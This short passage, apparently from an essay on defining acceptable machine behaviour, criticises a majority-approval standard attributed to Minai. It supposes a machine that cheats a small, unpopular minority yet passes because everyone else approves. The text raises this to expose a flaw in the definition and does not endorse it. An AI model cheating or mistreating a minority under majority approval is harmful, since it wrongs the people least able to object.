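Requiring only that almost everyone find a machine's behaviour acceptable creates another problem. A machine that cheated a small, unpopular minority could pass, as long as everyone else approved. The cruel heir's serfs would have been too numerous to leave out of "almost everyone" in Minai's definition, but a smaller group that its neighbours had always mistreated could be left out.
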